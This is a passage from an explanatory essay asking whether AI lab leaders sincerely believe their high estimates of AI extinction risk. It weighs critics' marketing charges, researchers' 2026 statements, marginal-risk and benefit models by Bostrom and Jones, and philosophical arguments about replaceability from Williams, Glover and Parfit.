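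The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who hosts the *All-In* podcast with Sacks, made a similar charge in September 2026. When Amodei called for slower development, Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making the case to "stop open source" (models that anyone can download and adapt) and to "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath reads Anthropic's AI safety case as a competitive moat play* (2026) reproduced the post. Other skeptics think the warnings are simply advertising.

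A day before that post, Palihapitiya had compared Anthropic to the tobacco company Philip Morris, in remarks quoted in Duprey's *Chamath Palihapitiya* (2026). He said that Anthropic was talking about a deadly product while preparing to sell shares without disclosing the danger to investors. This accusation assumes that the danger is real, so it is hard to reconcile with the charge that Anthropic is inventing the danger as marketing. On the same podcast, Sacks argued that Anthropic had to either disown its safety researchers or admit that it shared their fears.

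Anthropic's prospectus warned of "existential risks to humanity" (Direct Message News, *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"*, 2026). This warning addresses the complaint about disclosure, but it is little evidence of what Amodei believes, because securities law requires companies to tell investors what could go wrong.

The accusers have interests too. Sacks advises a president who wants AI to advance quickly, and *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) names the administration's whole approach after the podcast. Interests on either side don't settle who is right, because a warning can be true even when the person giving it profits from it. Sacks and Palihapitiya have shown that Anthropic could benefit from fear, which gives listeners a reason to look for better evidence than its leaders' word.

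### Warnings that came before the products

The founders' early warnings make it less likely that they made up the danger to sell their models. Legg gave his estimate of extinction in 2011. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei and Christiano wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016, as Chivers (2026) noted in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Anthropic was founded in 2021.

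These dates make it very unlikely that anyone invented the fear to promote ChatGPT or Claude. They don't rule out a commercial motive, because a founder with nothing to sell yet can still raise money and recruit idealists by promising to build something dangerous carefully. Old statements also don't prove that the speaker still believes them. Altman's warnings have become milder since 2015, which could mean that he changed his mind, finds alarm less useful now, or both.

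Most large technology companies have not promoted AI by warning of catastrophe, which is another reason to doubt the marketing theory. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were more hysterical than valid. Both have sold or promoted a great deal of AI without such warnings. This weakens the charge against the industry as a whole more than the charge against Anthropic, which has long presented itself as the responsible lab and might gain from warnings that would only embarrass Microsoft.

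Leaders also express fear to smaller audiences. Axios reporters say that when they privately ask AI leaders about their worst worry, almost all name a pathogen designed with AI's help. But the leaders still know they are talking to a reporter, and a terrible epidemic would not necessarily cause human extinction. Colleagues are better placed than reporters to know what the leaders believe.

### The statements of September 2026

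On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and announced it on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

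Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He said many executives and senior researchers choose milder words for the press than he hears from them. If he is right, the leaders' public statements understate their fear, which is the opposite of what Sacks alleges.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed within hours. He is the Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Unlike most of the leaders' figures, his estimate has both a specific event and a deadline. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected his post and several others. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and that the company was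 not clearly on track to have one.

Duprey attributed the estimate of more than 10 percent to a safety researcher who had left Anthropic and written it in a resignation note on Slack. Duprey conflated two people. Hubinger gave the estimate publicly and stayed at Anthropic, while Coxon, who had worked on pretraining, left. The difference matters for judging their motives, because Coxon no longer had to promote Anthropic and Hubinger was still employed there.

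Other researchers joined in. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more careful, saying he didn't know his probability of literal extinction, but he found the current pace "frankly terrifying" and thought humanity would need luck to avoid all the bad outcomes. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1 percent better chance of survival.

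Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that many people took Hubinger's post for either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing before Anthropic's share offering. A blunder is easier to believe, because a company trying to impress investors could advertise the power of its models without having its own head of alignment science announce that it has no plan for controlling their successors. Palihapitiya, a critic of Anthropic, thought the statements might sink the offering.

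Coxon's testimony is the most useful because he reports what executives and senior colleagues say in private, although he is one witness and named none of them. The statements by Hubinger and the others are good evidence of their own views. Thomas gives up nothing until someone gives him a way to make the trade he offered, but the offer would be an odd thing to write if he thought the danger was a sales pitch. People who disagreed with Coxon may have kept quiet, so the replies don't show what proportion of lab employees share his fear. They also don't show that the fear is justified, since sincere experts are often wrong, or prove that the employees' chief executives are sincere.

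Still, if the estimates were insincere, many people at rival companies, including some who have since left, would have to be keeping up the same pretense. It is much simpler to suppose that most of them mean what they say. Altman and Musk are harder to judge because none of these statements is specifically about them.

### Beliefs that do not guide action

In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) pointed out that Amodei mostly agreed with Coxon but still published a plan to keep building. The two men held similar beliefs about the danger but reached opposite conclusions about whether to stay, so knowing that a belief is sincere isn't enough to determine what someone who holds it should do.

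A person can sincerely hold a belief without letting it affect his decisions. This could happen if he never meant his number as a literal probability. Axios noted that inside a lab, 10 percent can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas almost nobody would accept a 10 percent chance of disaster from an airplane. A researcher who says "10 percent" and means "I have no idea, and it could be terrible" is being honest, but he hasn't worked out what he would do differently if the answer were 1 percent or 40.

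Someone who hears the same fear from colleagues every week, and sees them all keep working, may get used to it and come to treat it as a fact about the industry instead of a reason to change his plans. Musk, who has gone from asking for regulation to making jokes, seems to be an example.

A belief guides action if the person would act differently without it. Coxon passes this test, since he says he left because of the danger. Hubinger probably passes too, because he spends his working life on alignment. Amodei is harder to judge. Anthropic pays for safety research and he has disclosed a delay in training, but someone who put the risk at 1 percent might do the same to protect his company's reputation. He might also believe the risk is 25 percent and think that building is the best response to it, in which case the belief does guide his actions.

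In September 2026, Sacks told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He also asked why companies that want to slow down need the government's permission, a challenge that Bolt (2026) took up in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*. Companies don't need permission, so a leader who thinks slower development would be safer but keeps up the pace has to explain why slowing down unilaterally wouldn't make people safer, and that explanation has to include what rivals would do next.

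## When building is consistent with believing in a high risk

A leader who thinks slower development would be safer may still be consistent in keeping up the pace, depending on what he thinks would happen if he did something else. His choice is consistent if none of his other options looks better to him after he weighs each option's possible outcomes by how likely and how good or bad he thinks they are.

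Whether building is consistent with believing in a high risk depends on the alternatives as much as on the probabilities. Besides building at full speed or closing the company, the head of a lab could train new models more slowly, stay a step behind rivals instead of trying to pass them, or quit and campaign for a treaty. Even if building at full speed is better than closing, it isn't consistent with that belief when building at half the speed would be better than both.

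People act coherently when their actions fit their beliefs, but the beliefs can still be false or the actions wrong. Someone who jumps out of a window because he believes his house is on fire acts coherently, even if the smoke came from a neighbor's barbecue. So does a burglar who follows a good plan. Sincere people can also act incoherently, for example by driving to work while believing that their brakes are failing. An executive who privately puts the risk at 1 percent, but says 25 percent to attract idealistic recruits, is lying, yet his decision to build fits what he believes.

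Almost any action makes sense given some set of beliefs, so it is also easy to adopt beliefs that justify a decision after making it. An executive who badly wants to build can persuade himself that his company makes everyone safer. So he has to actually hold the beliefs that would make building sensible, and his evidence for them should be good enough to convince him if a competitor offered it.

### Total risk and marginal risk

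The leaders' percentages are estimates of total risk, the probability of catastrophe from all AI development combined. Each leader's decision whether to build can change that total only by the marginal risk, which is the difference his own lab's participation makes.

The marginal risk of building is the chance of catastrophe if the lab builds minus the chance if it stays out, and it can be negative. If a leader cares only about avoiding catastrophe, and his only alternative is staying out, building is coherent as long as the marginal risk is zero or negative.

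Suppose p0 is 25 percent (all numbers here are invented). If the lab adds 2 points of risk by speeding up the whole field but removes 3 through its safety work, p1 is 24 percent and building is consistent with the leader's beliefs. If the safety work removes only 1 point, p1 is 26 percent, and by his own estimates the leader should stay out unless building brings some other benefit he values enough to justify the added risk.

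We therefore can't tell whether he is consistent from his estimate of the total risk alone, which is about 25 percent in both cases. A founder's work may be very useful even if he puts the total at 80 percent, provided it would be 85 percent without him, and reckless even if he puts it at 5 percent, if it would otherwise be 1 percent.

If the catastrophe is extinction, one percentage point of risk means about 80 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people. A difference of a point or two is also far smaller than the uncertainty in the total estimates, since Amodei's 2023 range was 15 points wide. The comparison may still be possible, just as people can know that seat belts make driving safer without knowing their own chance of dying in a crash. But they know this from crash statistics, and there is no equivalent data for superintelligence.

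The two effects are also hard to separate. Amodei uses the term "race to the top" for competition in which one company's safety practices push rivals to match them. He wrote in November 2026 that it works better for the leading company, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In the example, a more successful lab might remove 6 points instead of 3 while adding 5 instead of 2.

He nonetheless believes p1 is below p0. He helped found Anthropic on the theory that the company could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without Anthropic. This is the right kind of claim for reconciling building with belief in a high risk, though he attached no numbers to it.

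The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a more tentative version of this reasoning when he took a job at Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that the company might do harm by intensifying the race, bringing dangerous systems sooner, and doing risky development of its own. He weighed these harms against useful things that frontier labs are well placed to do and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do. He felt worse about the current landscape when he imagined it without Anthropic, but he was less sure than he would have liked that the company does more good than harm.

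Carlsmith applied the same test to himself. He thought it could be right to work at a lab that makes the world worse, as long as his own work there made it better. An alignment researcher and a chief executive at the same company can therefore get different answers, because the researcher might lower the risk even if the company raises it.

### Each lab alone and all of them together

Suppose four labs are building and the total risk of catastrophe is 24 percent. Each leader believes that if only his lab quit, the other three would absorb its customers and staff and take less care, raising the risk to 25 percent. Each also believes that if all four stopped together, the risk would fall to 5 percent because only weaker developers would remain. Staying is consistent with each leader's beliefs, even though by their own estimates the risk is 19 points higher than it would be if all four stopped.

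In the usual prisoner's dilemma, each person does what is best for himself at the group's expense. But even if these four wanted only to prevent a catastrophe, they would still face one decision as individuals and a different one as a group.

So a leader can say "we should all stop" and "I won't stop alone" without contradicting himself. But he can't coherently be indifferent to a joint stop, because by his own numbers it would lower the risk nineteen times as much as his staying does. He should be putting real effort into getting an agreement, unless he thinks that's hopeless or that the other downsides of stopping would be too great. Carlsmith seems to hold both positions. He joined a lab, but he thinks the benefits wouldn't justify the risk if there were no race, and he favors strong, coordinated restraint.

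If each of the four leaders builds because he thinks he is the most careful, at least three of them are mistaken, so this excuse cannot be valid for all of them.

Some people at the labs want to slow down together. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI's capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei argued that if labs coordinated, they would have the time they need without losing their commercial position.

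But he doesn't want everyone to stop together. In his November essay, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Whether a stop is feasible depends on what other companies and countries would do. Calling it undesirable is a judgment about what everyone should do together, and his belief that Anthropic lowers the risk can't support that judgment. To support it, he needs to show either that the labs can make the total risk small while they keep building, or that the benefits are worth the remaining risk.

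### The cosmic dice

Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risk very small, which is why his November essay rejects the picture of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) had already called the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling, presumably because people who think they can't change the odds won't try.

He is right that the odds aren't fixed and depend partly on what people do about the danger. This is a good reply to a fatalist, but a weaker one to Coxon's charge that the labs are gambling with everyone's lives, because a gamble doesn't need fixed odds. People blame a driver who crashes at ninety on an icy road because he controlled his speed.

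If the risk of catastrophe depends on how fast a lab trains its models, how long it tests them and what it releases, its leaders are responsible for each of those choices and for whatever each adds to the danger. They would have less to answer for if the risk were fixed, because their only decision would be whether to build.

The argument also fits awkwardly with Amodei's own forecast of 25 percent. If, for illustration, the right choices would lower the risk to 2 percent and the wrong ones would leave it at 50, his forecast implies nearly an even chance that people will choose wrongly. Those people could be rivals or governments, but also his own staff or Amodei himself.

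In his September essay, Amodei identifies one of the wrong choices as building AI too fast, which he calls "reckless". He writes that using even an extra year or two for alignment work could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong. So he thought the pace at the time was keeping the danger higher than it had to be, and Anthropic was helping to set that pace. His call for a slowdown follows from this view, and it is more coherent than praising good choices without addressing the pace.

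A single lab controls only part of the danger. Amodei can decide how Anthropic trains its models, but he doesn't control what rivals do or how hard alignment turns out to be. So even if humanity as a whole could make the risk very small, Anthropic's own choices might not reduce it.

He adds in the November essay that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This is a weak condition, because someone who thought disaster was 90 percent likely would still think safety was possible. A stricter condition would depend on how likely the labs are to succeed at their current speed.

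### Accepting the risk for the benefits

A leader could also admit that his company makes a catastrophe more likely but think the benefits are worth it. Let L be how bad he thinks the catastrophe would be, and B how much good his building adds if things go well, weighted by how likely that is. Building is then better than staying out when B is greater than (p1 − p0) × L, where p1 − p0 is the risk his company adds. The best-known calculations of this sort are for humanity as a whole, so they use total risk rather than the risk one lab adds.

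The philosopher Nick Bostrom made many people worry about AI with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. The patient may die during the operation but will certainly die without it, and about 170,000 people already die every day.

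His simplest model compares the life expectancy of people now alive if superintelligence is built at once with their life expectancy if it is never built. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence ended aging, so that everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, the average would be about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

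Most of that result comes from the 1,400 years, but the argument still holds with a much smaller gain. If success added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33 percent. At Amodei's 25 percent, the break-even gain is a little over 13 years. His 25 percent also covers outcomes other than extinction, so on this calculation an even smaller gain would be enough.

Bostrom then lets people wait. In this version everyone faces a constant yearly chance of dying before superintelligence, m0, which he sets at 1/40, and a much lower one afterwards, m1, at 1/1,400. Safety work shrinks the risk at a continuous rate r. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die who would otherwise have lived for centuries. His equations imply that the best moment to launch comes when the remaining risk has fallen to (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r), or immediately if it is already below that. For someone who starts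 at 25 percent, this gives the following waits:

| Safety work cuts the remaining risk by | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 69% | None |
| 10% a year | 19% | 2.8 years |
| 50% a year | 3.4% | 2.9 years |
| 90% a year | 1.0% | 1.4 years |

It is best to launch right away if safety work hardly helps, since waiting then only leads to more deaths, while a short wait is enough if safety work helps a great deal. Preferring earlier benefits or being averse to risk changes the best waiting time, but usually doesn't make it very long. Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest just after the dangerous system exists, when researchers can study it directly. His tentative advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly toward the capability and then pause before using it fully.

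Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarized Bostrom's argument in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it" (Clark, 2026). The heading does not necessarily reflect Clark's own opinion.

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, took up the question after seeing people like Altman both praise AI and warn about it, according to SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) starts with the benefits of higher consumption rather than longer lives. He supposes that AI raises annual consumption growth from the historical 2 percent to 10 percent, but brings a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year that people use it. He says that he made up the risk figures.

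As people get richer, they have more to lose, and each extra dollar matters less to them. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, roughly six times what a person consumes in a year. In Jones's model, people should keep using AI until that ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 in this case.

How long people should use AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as they get richer. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, an assumption economists call log utility, they should use AI for 40 years. They would end up 55 times richer and would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit shrinks fast enough that well-being has an upper limit, they should stop after four and a half years and accept only about a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the annual risk of extinction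 is 2 percent instead of 1, they shouldn't start at all, even with log utility.

In Jones's second model, adopting AI carries a single risk of extinction. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. The parameter γ measures how fast extra money loses its value, and γ = 1 is log utility.

| What AI brings if it goes well | γ near 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
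| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, and death rates fall by half | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

Even infinite wealth can't justify an extinction risk of 10 to 25 percent, unless people value money in a way that Jones himself finds unappealing. Longer life can, because the years of life gained are the same kind of thing as the years lost. A leader who defends building at these odds by pointing to its benefits therefore has to rely on medical ones.

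### Whether future generations count

Bostrom states that he counts only people who are alive now. This excludes everyone who might be born later, who would account for most of the loss from extinction. In 2003 he argued that if future people count, even very long delays can be worth it when they make humanity more likely to survive.

A rough calculation shows how much the case for delay depends on whether future people count. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8 percent of the world's population. Suppose superintelligence would save all of them. If only people alive today count, delaying it by a year is justified when that lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 of a percentage point. If we also count 800 billion future people who would live if we avoided extinction, a reduction of less than a hundredth of a point is enough.

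Jones found that giving more weight to the future pushes the acceptable risk toward zero if AI brings only wealth. But if AI also halves death rates, giving more weight to the future can push the acceptable risk above 90 percent, because every later generation would enjoy the longer lives. His model assumes, however, that AI must be built now or never. If we could wait for a safer version and our grandchildren would still get the same medicine, there is no reason to risk their existence for it.

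Jones also points out that his calculations treat a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. By that measure, a 25 percent chance of extinction is no worse than killing two billion people for certain. Most people would find killing two billion people monstrous, and many also think extinction is worse still, because nobody would be left to carry on. He acknowledges that this view would lead to lower cutoffs.

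Readers raised similar complaints in the discussion posted with Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Jan Kulveit objected that, besides years of healthy life for themselves, ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another commenter argued that by this reasoning earlier generations, who were also all going to die, should have staked everything on slim hopes of immortality, and that humanity would then probably have died out long ago.

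Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies, and that he wouldn't endorse it as the whole truth. He also thought governments behave as if they care more about current citizens than about everyone who might live over the coming ages. This is true, but someone can care less about future people than about his neighbors and still be appalled at the idea that there will be no future people.

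The mathematician Olle Haggstrom didn't accept this defense. In *Full speed ahead!*, he argued that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis now and the other half later. He also doubted that an average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and he complained that Bostrom never mentions consent.

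Selfishness raises the risk a person can rationally accept. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that people who mainly value their own survival should be willing to take bigger ones. A middle-aged founder who wanted above all to escape death could therefore build consistently with a belief in a 25 percent risk of catastrophe, though that motive would be alarming.

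### Benefits that can wait

Even if one accepts Bostrom's moral assumptions, his 97 percent is the risk cutoff for building superintelligence now instead of never. Hardly anyone has to choose between those, because it could also be built later, and a cure for cancer that arrives in 2034 instead of 2031 is still a cure. So the benefits are a strong argument against giving up superintelligence forever, but a much weaker one against delaying it.

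Delaying AI also harms people, because some will die of diseases it could have helped cure. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago.

But the harm from delay is small compared with the risks these leaders describe. Suppose two extra years would lower the chance of extinction from 25 percent to 15 percent. If superintelligence would have saved everyone who died in those two years, delay would lead to the deaths of about 1.6 percent of the people now alive, but it would lower the chance of everyone dying by 10 percentage points. The drop to 15 percent is hypothetical, but it is a modest reading of Amodei's claim that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

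For a delay of a few years, Bostrom's model overstates the deaths from waiting about threefold. He turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year instead of 62 million. The gap narrows over several decades as today's population ages. A more realistic death rate would lengthen the optimal waits in his model, which are already nearly three years for someone who starts at a 25 percent risk of catastrophe, if safety work makes moderate or brisk progress.

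Jones's 2023 paper did not model delay, although he noted that waiting until people can lower the risk may be the best policy. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) added pauses to the model. In August 2025, Houlden reported a coding error in those results. The corrected code shows that pausing is best in some cases.

AI short of superintelligence might also bring much of the good. Bostrom concedes that waiting as long as 50 years for superintelligence could make sense if effective anti-aging treatments were on the way without it, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is. He doubts that weaker AI would cut death rates quickly, since new treatments need long trials. Supporters of Plan A, a proposed slowdown, are more hopeful about the meantime. As Rodriguez and Cox described it in July 2026, the plan would delay superintelligence while economic growth still roughly doubled every year.

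A delay is worthwhile only if people use the time well. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful developers or into secret military programs, or computing power might accumulate and make progress more sudden when the pause ends. He worries least about a leading lab using its head start to take extra precautions, since that needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

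A leader who builds at full speed for the sake of the benefits therefore needs a reason not to wait. One possible reason is that more time wouldn't make AI much safer, but Amodei believes it would. Another is that people will die in the meantime, but if he thinks a short delay would cut the risk of extinction by several percentage points, those deaths don't outweigh that reduction. He could also argue that someone worse will build the technology first if he waits, but that argument doesn't rest on the benefits.

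## "Someone will build it anyway"

The claim that someone worse will build AI first is older than three of the four labs. On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and wrote that "if it's going to happen anyway", it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should "start a Manhattan Project for AI". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message.

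Dario Amodei, the head of one of the labs that followed, made much the same argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He called the idea of stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He thought the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that its creation was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor. "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast," he wrote, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on.

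### The argument step by step

For a lab, the replaceability argument goes roughly like this:

1. If this lab doesn't build the technology, others will build much the same thing at about the same time.
2. So if the lab stays out, the danger stays about the same, or grows because the others are less careful.
3. What matters morally about taking part in something harmful is the difference one's own part makes to the harm.
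4. So the lab may take part, and if staying out would increase the danger, perhaps it ought to.

The first two steps are predictions and the third is a moral claim, so someone can accept the predictions and still reject the conclusion.

The argument has a weak version, in which the builder does no harm because the world would be just as dangerous without him, and a strong version, in which he does good because he is more careful than whoever would take his place. Altman's email contains both, since he thought AI would happen anyway and that Google was the wrong company to do it first.

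Anyone can use the weak version, including people who don't care about the danger. Defenders of British arms exports have used it for years. James Christensen recounts in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* that Prince Charles, after appearing at a Dubai arms fair, allegedly said that if the UK didn't sell weapons someone else would, and that the former foreign secretary Philip Hammond argued similarly. Christensen disputes the factual step, arguing that such sales do harm the regimes' victims.

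The weak version also has to be almost exactly true, because even a small increase in risk matters when the possible harm is extinction. If a lab's presence raises the chance of extinction by one in ten thousand, that adds 800,000 expected deaths. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argued in *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* that a nuclear engineer may reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but not the same chance of killing a million.

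The strong version can still hold if the builder speeds up development slightly, as long as the builder's extra care more than makes up for it. But unlike the weak version, it requires the builder to actually be safer than rivals.

### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known example of someone in this position is George, whom Bernard Williams invented in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife's work is straining the family. An older chemist offers to get him a post at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older man points out that if George refuses, the laboratory will keep running and the job will go to someone without scruples, who would probably push the research along faster.

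The strong version of the argument implies that George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams thinks utilitarians, who judge acts by their results, must find this answer obvious, while many other people would wonder whether it is right at all. He traces the disagreement to what he calls negative responsibility, the view that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. If each of us is instead specially responsible for our own actions, George has a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on how many weapons get made.

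A defender can answer that George is being squeamish, and that other people will suffer so that he can keep a clean conscience. Williams replies that this treats George's reluctance as an unpleasant feeling to get over, when George regards it as a judgment that the work is wrong. The reply is fair, but it is less persuasive when more lives are at stake. In Williams's other example, a captain is about to have twenty captives shot and offers to free nineteen if Jim, a visiting botanist, kills one. Williams accepts that Jim perhaps should shoot, but denies that this is obvious. A founder who really could lower the risk of extinction by a percentage point would save far more people in expectation than Jim could.

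A defender of this argument doesn't have to be a utilitarian. In a paper on replaceability and career choice, MacAskill (2014) argued that every moral theory should treat making a difference as one important consideration, and he thought it was often the dominant one in choosing a career.

But George would fill a vacancy at an existing laboratory, which would employ the same number of chemists whether or not he accepted. A lab founder creates another laboratory. George also has inside information about who would replace him, while a founder has to guess what a whole industry would do.

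Williams admits that examples like George's arbitrarily limit the choices, and that examples like Jim's leave out how the person got into the situation. Both omissions matter for a lab leader, who has options other than building AI or doing nothing, and who by 2026 is in a race he helped start.

### When refusing makes a difference

Jonathan Glover's position in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) is more favorable to the labs, because he thinks results should decide the matter. He too discusses a scientist who works on chemical weapons because someone else would do it otherwise. Glover points out that if this excuse is good enough for the scientist, it also excuses a hired killer or a torturer, since somebody will always take those jobs. But he asks whether the results would really be the same if the scientist refused, rather than declaring the work forbidden.

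He thinks a scientist's refusal usually makes a difference, even if someone else takes the job. The scientist can look for more useful research, while his replacement might not have done anything useful with the same freedom. Taking the job would make weapons work look more respectable to colleagues who trust him, whereas refusing on principle slightly discredits it and leaves him free to campaign against it without looking hypocritical. An applicant who was turned down would probably just complain about the job market, which would do nothing to discredit weapons work.

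Glover concedes that most people's refusals have little influence. He makes an exception for someone as prominent as Bertrand Russell, and the heads of frontier labs are much closer to Russell than to George. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic reached an enormous audience, although few people had heard of him before. A chief executive who quit for the same reason would presumably get at least as much attention. A defender could answer, probably correctly, that people listen to Amodei's warnings because he runs a lab. But they would still remember who he was if he left, and he could then say he had given up a fortune over the risk.

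Glover thinks spirals are the effects people most often underrate. If people sell a currency because others are selling it, each sale weakens confidence and leads to more sales. Each seller correctly expects the others to sell, and together they cause the collapse they feared. A founder who starts a lab because rivals are building may likewise give those rivals, and people who haven't started yet, a reason to hurry.

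Glover doesn't think such effects always count against taking the job, and he is impatient with people who refuse only to keep their own hands clean. He retells Dostoevsky's story of a wicked old woman in a lake of fire, whose one good deed was giving a beggar an onion. An angel starts pulling her out with it. When other sinners grab hold, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks. If a founder could make everyone safer, Glover's view would favor building, but he would have to count all the effects, including those on his rivals.

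### Harms that several people cause together

Glover and Parfit both argue that individually harmless acts can add up to a serious harm. In Glover's example, a hundred bandits each steal a villager's lunch. The next week they have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from each of the hundred plates. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but every lunch is gone. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the harm. This is an answer to a lab that calls its contribution too small to matter, but not to one that says someone else would make the same contribution if it didn't.

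Parfit's example of two murderers addresses the excuse that someone else will build it anyway. X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. If an act were wrong only when it made a difference, neither would have acted wrongly, which is absurd. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself.

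If this is right, step 3 of the replaceability argument is false as it stands. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the others are all actually building, like the two men who fired, so none of them can excuse itself just by pointing to the rest. A defender might object that murderers intend to kill and lab leaders don't, but people can also be wrong to take part in something reckless, and several of the leaders have said how dangerous they think their work is.

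The defender can find a better reply in Parfit's own work. In another case, X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save a different person's life, but only by doing something that kills the poisoned man at once and without pain. Parfit thinks Y should do it, because the man will soon die anyway and the other person will live. A founder could claim to be in Y's position, unable to stop a danger that is already coming but able to improve the outcome.

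The comparison works only if the danger is coming whatever the founder does, and his work does some good that wouldn't happen otherwise. The first condition is hard for all the labs to meet at once. Each believes its rivals have already created the danger, but much of it comes from what all the labs are doing.

Parfit also considers people who each do the best they can given what the others are doing, although together they could have done better. He says each has acted rightly, but they may have acted wrongly as a group. This describes fairly well a lab leader who sincerely believes the risk would rise if he alone quit, and who works hard for a joint slowdown. A leader who builds for profit and mentions his rivals when people complain is closer to the man with the gun.

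So the weak version doesn't morally justify building, even if its predictions are correct. The strong version can, but only if the founder is right about what would have happened without him.

### From one lab to four

Hassabis and Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* cites DeepMind's success as probably one of the major reasons for founding OpenAI. Musk replied to Altman's proposal with "Probably worth a conversation", and OpenAI was founded about six months later.

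OpenAI's founders had a race in mind from the start. In an early plan he sent Musk, Altman gave the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it for "individual empowerment", according to court exhibits collected by Tech Emails. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won. Co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever described Musk as worried that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", as Transformer reported in *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

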